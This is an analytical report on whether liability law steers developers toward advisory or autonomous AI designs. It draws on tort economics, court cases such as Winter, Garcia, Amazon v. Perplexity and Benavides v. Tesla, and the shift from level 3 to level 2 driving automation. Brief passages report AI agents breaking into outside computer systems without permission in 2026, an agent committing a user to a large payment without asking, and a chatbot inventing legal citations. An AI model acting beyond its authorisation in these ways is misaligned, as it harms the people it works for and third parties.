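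Some victims never sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident that causes a loss of 100 is certain to happen unless the company spends 1 on care, which would reduce the probability to 1%. Suing would cost the victim 200, so nobody sues, the company takes no care, and the loss occurs every time. If victims were certain to sue, the company would take care, and the expected total cost would fall to 4, including the occasional lawsuit. The developer of an agent that makes thousands of $100 mistakes could escape liability in the same way.

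Other victims sue but can't prove what caused their loss. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a company loses three payments in 10,000 to fraud, and a new agent's errors add two more. If nobody can tell the losses apart, each has a 40% chance of having been caused by the agent, so the developer pays for none of them. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which the developer would pay 40% of each of the five losses, which adds up to the two its agent caused.

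When victims rarely identify who harmed them, Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. A company that pays for only one in five of the harms it causes should pay five times the harm when it does pay. If autonomous systems' errors were unusually hard to trace, the rule would set higher damages for them, but only high enough to restore full liability. It wouldn't favor advice where review costs more than it saves.

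Insurance can preserve or remove the incentive to review, depending on whether insurers price autonomy separately. If an insurer can see whether a system has an effective check and lowers the premium accordingly, an insured developer will make the same choice as one that pays for harm directly. If the insurer offers full cover at the same premium for both designs, the check costs $4 and saves the developer nothing. Companies with few assets have little reason to buy full cover. A firm with $10,000 insuring against a $100,000 claim would be paying mostly to protect $90,000 that it could never lose.

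Shavell considers remedies including compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements. A legislature can also extend liability to a second company that has some control over the risk and can afford to pay. For AI agents, an obvious candidate is the company that supplies the underlying model. Experience with medical implants is a reason for caution about this approach.

### How liability has changed what companies develop

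*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) recounts the case of Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Its implants contained a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to fail, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of its polymer. DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also left the market.

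Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the product failures themselves might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability risk in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from avoiding unsafe ones.

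If courts held AI model suppliers liable for harm caused by any agent built on their models, the suppliers might refuse to serve the riskiest uses, as DuPont did with its polymers. That would reduce autonomy, but it could also deprive advisory products of the models they need. Model suppliers have more reason to keep supplying than DuPont did, because they earn a large share of their revenue from the products at risk. They can also monitor how customers use a model, which a polymer supplier can't easily do with its material.

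In the implant case, a supplier's risk far exceeded its revenue. Smaller liability costs seem to have had the opposite effect. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared the liability costs of large US manufacturers in the 1980s with their spending on research and development. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised the intensity of this spending by 15%, but at very high levels the effect was negative. The study compared different firms over a few years, so innovative firms might simply have attracted more liability. Still, the result fits the idea that moderate liability encourages companies to design around a risk, while extreme liability drives them away from risky products.

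Evidence from tort reform is closer to the case of a company choosing AI software, because it concerns the liability of a product's users. Between 1985 and 2005, some US states capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that the caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%, mostly after five years. The effect was strongest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopedics, and the caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments. The likely explanation is that doctors buy tools that lower their risk of being sued, so demand for those tools falls when the risk does.

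Airlines that had to compensate stranded passengers would likewise have reason to buy software that made fewer errors, but they wouldn't necessarily want an employee to approve each booking. If a second model could catch errors more cheaply, they could use that instead, and the product could remain fully autonomous. The tort reform study therefore supports the claim that liability can direct invention toward lower risk, but it offers no particular evidence that liability favors advisory designs.

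Lawsuits can delay safer designs before they encourage them. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Major litigation lasted about seven years on average, and during it a firm was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, other product categories were unaffected, and the devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than the earlier ones. The delay may occur because lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a lawsuit, since a plaintiff may be able to use the redesign as evidence that the original was defective. An AI developer facing suits over its agent might hesitate to add a human approval step for the same reason.

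The study also found that other rules affect how often companies are sued. For two decades, US regulators kept reports of injuries and malfunctions in 100 device categories out of their public database, and whether such reports were public substantially affected how likely lawsuits were. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval took precedence over state law, there were fewer lawsuits over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Public reporting of AI incidents could therefore make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. A certificate that shielded approved agents from lawsuits would make them pay for less, and could cancel out a liability rule that favored advisory designs.

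## How current liability law treats advice and action

Existing law gives rough values for the two liability shares in the airline example, the share a company pays when its software acts and the share it pays when the software only advises. US courts have traditionally held publishers liable for very little of the harm caused by bad information, which could make advisory designs cheaper to sell. But lawsuits over chatbots have put that protection in doubt, and courts have ruled on very few cases involving agents.

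### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled that they couldn't sue the publisher under product liability law, because that law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

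Ten years earlier, the same court had treated a chart as a product. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings seemed to have the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. The court held that this mismatch made the chart defective. In *Winter*, the judges compared such charts to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

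The court's distinction between charts and mushroom guides isn't the same as the one between action and advice, because a chart doesn't fly the plane. A navigation app that only gives directions seems closer to the chart than to the mushroom guide. Advisory software has therefore never had a secure claim to lighter liability, even in the court that stated that protection most clearly.

The European Union's highest court reached a result like *Winter* in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court ruled that bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

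### When a professional takes the advice

Developers can also face less liability because a professional stands between their product and the person it harms. US courts apply a version of this principle to medicines. A drug company generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, and a doctor who then prescribes carelessly is liable under malpractice law.

Herbosch (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*. If a doctor knows a tool's error rate and uses it anyway, holding only the developer responsible makes little sense. Herbosch argues that users should bear more responsibility when they are better able to make an informed decision, and that developers should warn them about the tool's limits.

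In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. It fined them $5,000, and OpenAI paid nothing.

A business that uses a chatbot to serve customers can bear liability in the same way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$800 because its chatbot misdescribed the rules for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

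An adviser is less protected from liability when the professional using the advice can't check it. The pilots in *Jeppesen* were professionals, but a pilot landing on instruments has to trust the chart. A careless user also isn't always solely liable. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury held Tesla liable for part of the damages from a crash in which the driver was also at fault.

### Lawsuits over conversations

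Most people who use chatbots have no professional between them and the chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will probably never produce an appeals court ruling.

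The distinction in *Garcia* gives plaintiffs a way around *Winter*. A printed book has few design features apart from its contents, but a chatbot has many, including how it remembers users and when it ends a conversation. A plaintiff can challenge those features without asking a court to treat words as products.

OpenAI faces many more suits. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen that allege ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints against the company on October 14, 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three suits in San Francisco that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families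 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in the city's courts who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

One of the suits closely resembles *Winter*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They argue that this was practicing medicine without a license, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. ChatGPT only gave advice, but it allegedly produced a plan for one patient, whereas someone writing a mushroom guide doesn't know who will read it. If courts find that difference important, the discount will shrink most for personalized advice, which is much of what advisory AI is for.

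OpenAI has a stronger defense when the user went on to commit a crime. It has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense would be weaker if an agent did the damage itself, because no other person's choice would come between the software and the harm.

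### What a developer owes when software acts

An agent's developer isn't automatically liable for what the agent does. US product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor. Herbosch explains that most AI errors come from training, so courts usually treat them as design defects. The developer then pays only if it could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to the negligence standard. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

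Herbosch suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This would raise the cost of both advisory and autonomous products.

The design-defect test could still favor advisory products. A plaintiff has to show that a safer design was available, and for an agent, an obvious candidate is an approval step, which advisory products already have. If an agent books the wrong nonrefundable flight, the passenger can argue that a confirmation screen would have cost the developer almost nothing. The developer could respond that people approve most of what they see, and cite Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts in support.

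Malpractice law offers a way to set damages for an omitted check. When a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award the total harm multiplied by the lost chance. Herbosch proposes the same method for AI. In the airline example, companies that carelessly left out a check that catches half the errors would owe half of each loss. This would avoid the excessive checking that ordinary negligence damages can cause, and courts wouldn't have to work out which errors the check would have caught.

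Yao proposes that courts use an agent's logs to find where it departed from what the user had authorized. If the agent changed its plan without asking, the developer could be liable under product liability law, or under rules like those for employees who stray from their assigned work. Yao's proposed standard of care includes a requirement that the agent verify the limits of its task. A developer following that standard would have reason to make its agent ask before important steps, but could still let it take routine ones without asking.

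So far, users have sometimes paid instead. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Many of the mistakes agents make at work will likewise cost money without injuring anyone. US courts generally don't let a buyer recover purely financial losses from a product's maker in tort. They leave these losses to the contract, which often limits what a software company owes. If the invoice system sends $4,200 to a fraudster, its developer may owe very little whether the software paid by itself or a clerk approved the payment. For this kind of work, the developer's liability is probably almost the same under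 either design.

### New rules in California, the EU and the UK

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop, modify or use AI. Yao explains that it bars them from defending a lawsuit solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Without this law, a company might have tried to reduce its liability by making its software more autonomous. AB 316 rules out that strategy but does not impose extra liability for autonomy.

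The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, covers more of the developer's potential liability. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds makers of defective products liable even if they weren't careless. The victim normally has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

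The directive has no separate category for autonomous systems. But under its preamble, information isn't a product, so a company might argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, like the horseradish tip. The maker of a robot that drops a box on someone's foot couldn't argue that. This could make acting costlier than advising, but only for some harms. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover a company's financial losses, so it wouldn't help the victim of the invoice fraud.

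A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused a victim's harm once the victim had shown both. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims in countries without a similar rule still have to prove causation themselves, which Herbosch argues weakens the incentive to prevent harm.

On October 30, 2026, the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes the statement as explaining how existing laws apply to these agents, so the statement creates no new liability. In November, the regulators sent ministers a letter about what they expect of companies that sell these agents (DRCF, 2026).

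One of the four, the Financial Conduct Authority, has indicated that technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange borrowing, make payments or invest for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A developer could avoid some of that regulation by leaving the transaction to the customer, but not all of it, because UK law also regulates some advice, such as recommending a particular investment.

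### Whose computer makes the connection

In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled for the first time on how federal law applies to an AI agent, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorized to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

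The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Only the user's browser had communicated with Amazon's servers, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

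Calling the assistant a tool fits awkwardly with how regulators describe the technology. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* presents agents as a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf. But the court was interpreting one word in one statute. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying it had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort.

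Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, stresses that the result depended on how Perplexity had built its product. Courts might treat an agent differently if it contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers, or if it acted with less direction from the user. The second possibility would give developers some reason to limit autonomy, but no court has confirmed it.

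The first is more certain, and it has little to do with whether software advises or acts. If an agent on a customer's laptop buys toilet paper without asking, its developer is probably safe under this ruling. But if a service logs in to the customer's Amazon account from the developer's servers, its developer could be more exposed, even if the service only recommends what to reorder. The easiest way for developers to respond to the ruling is to run the agent on the customer's device, without reducing its autonomy.

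Website owners can still bring other claims. hiQ, a data company, won an important ruling on the CFAA against LinkedIn, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The Perplexity court noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against users, so an agent's users may face claims that its developer avoids.

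### Who has paid for the 2026 break-ins

During 2026, agents from several leading AI companies entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission, mostly during security tests. No developer appears to have paid damages for these intrusions. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law did not clearly settle who was liable. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve documents about one of the incidents, which suggests they are considering legal action.

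Charges under the CFAA seem unlikely. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that the companies didn't violate the law, partly because it requires intentional access and no person decided to break in. This gives autonomous designs a legal advantage. An employee who broke into the same system by hand, or knowingly approved an agent's plan to do so, would have acted intentionally. When the agent acts alone, prosecutors may find nobody with the required intent. AB 316 probably doesn't change this even in civil cases, because it only removes a defense, and the plaintiff still has to prove intent.

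Negligence law has no such gap, since a company can be careless about an agent without intending what it does. Victims may have chosen not to sue because the damage was small, as Techdirt suggests it was, or they may have settled privately. The lack of public payments is therefore only weak evidence of what a court would order after a more harmful break-in.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could turn uncertainty about liability into a price that developers would notice, but some insurers have chosen to exclude AI instead. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI in some of its professional and management policies. Neither distinguishes advice from action, but an exclusion can still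 encourage human review, because a company with assets to lose then has to pay for any harm itself.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla sells AI policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own safety standard. Such audits could justify a lower premium for a product with an effective human approval step. But no insurer appears to publish different prices for the same product with and without human approval, so a developer can't yet count on a saving.

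### How large the gap is

The airline example shows the largest gap in liability between advice and action that current law could create without punitive damages. Suppose courts made the companies pay for all the harm when software acted alone, and for none of it when an employee had approved the booking. If one booking in 100 went wrong at a cost of $900, using the software only for advice would save the companies $9 in liability per booking, more than the $4 cost of an employee's check. If only one in 1,000 went wrong, it would save them 90 cents, and they would drop the check.

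The liability gap between advisory and autonomous products is usually much smaller in practice. It is largest when a professional reviews advice about something that could injure a person, as when a doctor uses diagnostic software. The developer of that software might owe almost nothing, while the developer of an agent that treated patients without a doctor would have nobody to share liability with. The gap is narrower and uncertain for consumer products, because the suits against OpenAI could make advice nearly as costly as action. It hardly exists for office software whose mistakes cause only financial losses.

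Advice has produced far more litigation than action, but this is poor evidence that advice is legally riskier. Chatbots have been in use for longer than agents and by many more people, and families are much more likely to sue over a death than over a bad booking. The comparison will become fairer as agents spread to ordinary customers. For now, a developer who adds autonomy to a consumer chatbot already faces most of the legal risk of talking to the public, and the additional risk from autonomy may look small next to it.

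## Driving automation: what happened when liability shifted at a fixed level

Cars are the closest thing to a natural test of differential liability. Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to look away from the road while a suitable system drives, but a manufacturer that sells such a system takes on more of the responsibility for crashes. In 2026, the two German companies that sold these systems dropped them and turned to systems that the driver has to supervise.

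Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. At level 3, the driver may look away but must retake control on request. At level 4, the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. Level 2 is supervised, levels 3 and 4 are autonomous while switched on, and none of the three is advisory. The history of driving automation can therefore show whether liability moves manufacturers from autonomous designs to supervised ones, a smaller step than moving them to advisory ones.

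### Who is responsible at each level

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a United Nations rule for approving new car models, covers level 2. The driver stays responsible at all times, even when the car starts a lane change by itself. The car must check that the driver is engaged, by looking for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, warn a driver who isn't, and stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The regulation allows for the possibility that the software might not follow every country's traffic rules, and treats the driver's involvement as making up for this. Keeping the driver responsible therefore lets a manufacturer get approval for less capable software.

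UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems. According to the text on MarkLines, an automotive data service, these systems must perform the driving task "instead of the driver" and manage all situations, including failures. *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that the first version of the rule allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h in a single lane, so the system was useful mainly in traffic jams. A later version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes. RDW says the driver is ultimately responsible for assistance systems and the manufacturer for fully automated driving.

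The shift is less complete in Germany. The road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003), lets a person who switches on a level 3 system turn away from the traffic but still counts them as the driver. They must take over immediately when the car prompts them to, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The manufacturer's exposure grows mainly because a driver who was reading instead of watching the road, as the law allows, hasn't been careless. Even then, the car's keeper is liable without fault, so the victim normally claims from the keeper's insurer, which has to prove a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer.

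The duty to stay ready also makes level 3 less useful. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes und automatisiertes Fahren auf der Straße* (2018), a research note for the German parliament, pointed out that this duty keeps drivers from using the technology fully. A driver can answer email, for example, but can't sleep. The law thus raised the manufacturer's costs while limiting what the buyer got.

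### The retreat from level 3

BMW began fitting its level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, to the 7 Series in March 2024. It cost €6,000 and let drivers write emails or stream videos at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. BMW removed the option when it updated the model in spring 2026. The replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* put the likely price at about €1,450, the price on BMW's iX3.

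Mercedes' Drive Pilot was faster, reaching 95 km/h on German motorways from the end of 2024. It was also the first level 3 system on sale in the United States. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that American buyers paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, on certain highways in California and Nevada. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January 2026.

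Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, shelved its level 3 system before selling any cars with it. The company had said in February 2025 that the system was ready for deployment. Six months later, three people familiar with the matter blamed high costs, technical problems and doubts about demand, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025). EVMagz reported that a Stellantis spokesperson cited only limited demand and said the technology was still ready.

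The German companies gave similar explanations. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business emerged. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW was still developing the technology. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value to customers and the regulatory situation in the US, where companies have to repeat the complex process of certifying level 3 in each state.

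### Liability or weak demand

Industry analysts put more weight on liability than the companies do. TechInsights (2026) says level 3 is increasingly seen outside China as a commercial "liability trap", and S&P Global says liability is why levels 2 and 3 have developed so differently. The companies' own explanations are weak evidence against this. A manufacturer has good reason to talk about demand, because admitting that it worried about lawsuits would tell customers that it doubted its own system.

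BMW and Mercedes already knew how German law treated level 3 when they launched their systems. Regulation 171, which came into force later, in September 2024, allowed approval of much more capable level 2 systems. electrive reports that BMW's approval under that rule covers 60 countries. By contrast, S&P Global found that only a few countries, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had written the version of the level 3 rule that allows higher speeds into national law. The retreat from level 3 was therefore partly due to certification as well as liability.

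A rough calculation also suggests that ordinary accident claims were too small to be decisive. Suppose insuring a driver against other people's claims costs €400 a year for 12,000 km of driving, 2,000 km of it in level 3. If the system is as safe as the driver and the manufacturer has to pay every claim from its use, those claims cost the manufacturer about €67 a year, or €670 over ten years. BMW's level 3 option cost €4,550 more than its level 2 one. Even if the claims cost three times as much as estimated, they would account for less than half of that difference.

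But a manufacturer may worry more about very large losses than about average claims. One software fault can cause the same crash in thousands of cars, and a jury can award far more against a large company than against a driver. A company might reasonably pay to avoid those risks even if they added little to its expected costs.

Hardware probably accounts for much of the price difference. BMW's level 3 system needed lidar, an expensive sensor that measures distance with lasers. WardsAuto reports that upgrading Mercedes' new level 2 system to level 3 would mainly require backup systems for steering, braking and power. A car needs those backups if nobody is watching when something breaks. Cost and legal responsibility are therefore connected, because Regulation 157 requires a level 3 car to handle its own failures, while Regulation 171 can leave much of that work to the driver of a level 2 car.

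Buyers, meanwhile, were paying a lot for a feature they could rarely use. BMW's level 3 system let drivers read at 60 km/h, while its less autonomous system let them drive hands-free at 130 km/h, which is more useful on most journeys. Most likely, liability made level 3 expensive, and buyers wouldn't pay enough to cover the cost because its limits were so narrow. If so, the law did help make the less autonomous design more profitable, which is what advocates of steering hope to achieve with AI. But a better level 3 system might have stayed on the market under the same liability.

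### More driving by the machine

The designs that replaced level 3 are awkward for those advocates, because the new systems do more of the driving.

| System | Level | Top speed | Where it works | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | 60 km/h | German motorways | Retake control on request |
| BMW Motorway & City Assistant | 2 | 130 km/h | Motorways, and traffic lights in towns | Watch the road throughout |
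| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 3 | 95 km/h in Germany, 40 mph in the US | German motorways, some highways in two US states | Retake control on request |
| Mercedes hands-free and navigation-guided systems | 2 | 130 km/h on motorways | Motorways, and city streets from 2027 | Watch the road throughout |

*Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) described the company's plans in November. Its hands-free system can start a lane change on its own to overtake a slower car. A second system, due in the first half of 2027, will follow the whole navigation route, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights in dense city traffic. Drive Pilot did none of this in cities. The law changed who is liable for the driving much more than it changed how much of the driving is automated.

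Under a similar rule, a developer could sell a supervised invoice system to more customers than an autonomous one, and with less testing, while the clerk supervising it would be held responsible for its mistakes. The rule would not have succeeded if its goal was for people to make the decisions.

Whether the new cars are safer depends on how well drivers supervise them. Regulation 171 anticipates that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, a form of automation bias. It also acknowledges that the car can detect when a driver's eyes leave the road but can't directly detect a wandering mind. Level 3 systems are designed to let drivers stop paying attention, but a level 2 driver who does so at 130 km/h removes the safeguard that justified the car's approval. An attentive level 2 driver, however, may catch errors that a level 3 driver would miss. Level 3 cars were probably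 too few and too slow for their crash record to show which level is safer.

### Disputes over which side of the line a car is on

Companies exploited the legal importance of supervision long before 2026. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in cars that drove themselves with an employee at the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, which state law defined as those able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because its cars had to be monitored. On the first day, one of the cars ran a red light. Uber blamed the employee, but The New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself.

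California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars a week after the launch. The permit cost $150 and about 20 companies already had one, so Uber could easily have complied. Instead, it sent the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The employee at the wheel was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

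The small company comma.ai responded to regulatory pressure by publishing its technology instead of selling it. In 2016 it planned to sell a $999 device that would steer certain cars and control their speed, and it stressed that drivers would keep all their responsibilities. In October, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote that it was still concerned about safety and demanded detailed information under threat of daily fines. The founder, George Hotz, canceled the product the next day. About a month later, comma.ai released its software and hardware plans for anyone to download. The letter stopped the sale, but the technology remained just as automated, and the regulator now had to deal with hobbyists instead of a manufacturer.

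Tesla kept its system at a level that required driver supervision, while its marketing suggested that the car could drive itself. In late 2020 it told the California DMV that its new feature for driving on city streets was a level 2 system and would remain one when finished. The feature therefore needed no autonomous vehicle permit. Tesla was then selling it in a $10,000 package called Full Self-Driving Capability. Regulation 171 discourages manufacturers from using terms that national authorities consider misleading. California pursued Tesla over its advertising, and the DMV concluded in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" had misled consumers.

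Tesla's statement about the level was nevertheless accurate, because the driver did have to supervise. A company can meet the legal definition by assigning a duty to a person, whether or not that person is likely to perform it, so the line between automation levels is harder to police than a false label.

### When the driver doesn't absorb all the blame

A driver's duty to supervise doesn't always protect the manufacturer from liability. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

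In August 2025 a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages raised Tesla's liability from a third of the harm to almost 1.9 times the harm.

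The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot in places like the crash site, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The block would have reduced automation and the camera would have strengthened human supervision, but the extra braking would have added automation. Liability for a supervised system can thus lead to more automation as well as less.

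The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, partly because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It warns that manufacturers will abandon useful features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more. This warning is somewhat persuasive, since a car without Autopilot would have given the jury less to criticize. But Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, so it was at least reasonable for the jury to ask why the car didn't do more.

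The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to just under $130 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

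A single verdict is also a poor guide to the usual share. Tesla won two jury trials in California in 2023 over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. Still, *Benavides* makes level 2 riskier for manufacturers than the text of Regulation 171 suggests, which narrows the liability advantage that helped level 2 displace level 3. If courts follow it, manufacturers will have more reason to make sure drivers actually watch the road.

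### Waymo without a driver

Waymo accepted the responsibility that other companies avoided. It runs its own fleet of level 4 taxis, so it has no driver to share the blame with. The company grew out of a Google project that tested a supervised motorway system on its own employees in the early 2010s. Cameras recorded some of them napping or using their phones, and Google dropped the idea in favor of cars that didn't need a driver's attention.

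A company that has to pay for all of its crashes can still do well if it has few of them. Waymo bears full responsibility and has kept growing. Fortune reported in November 2026 that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

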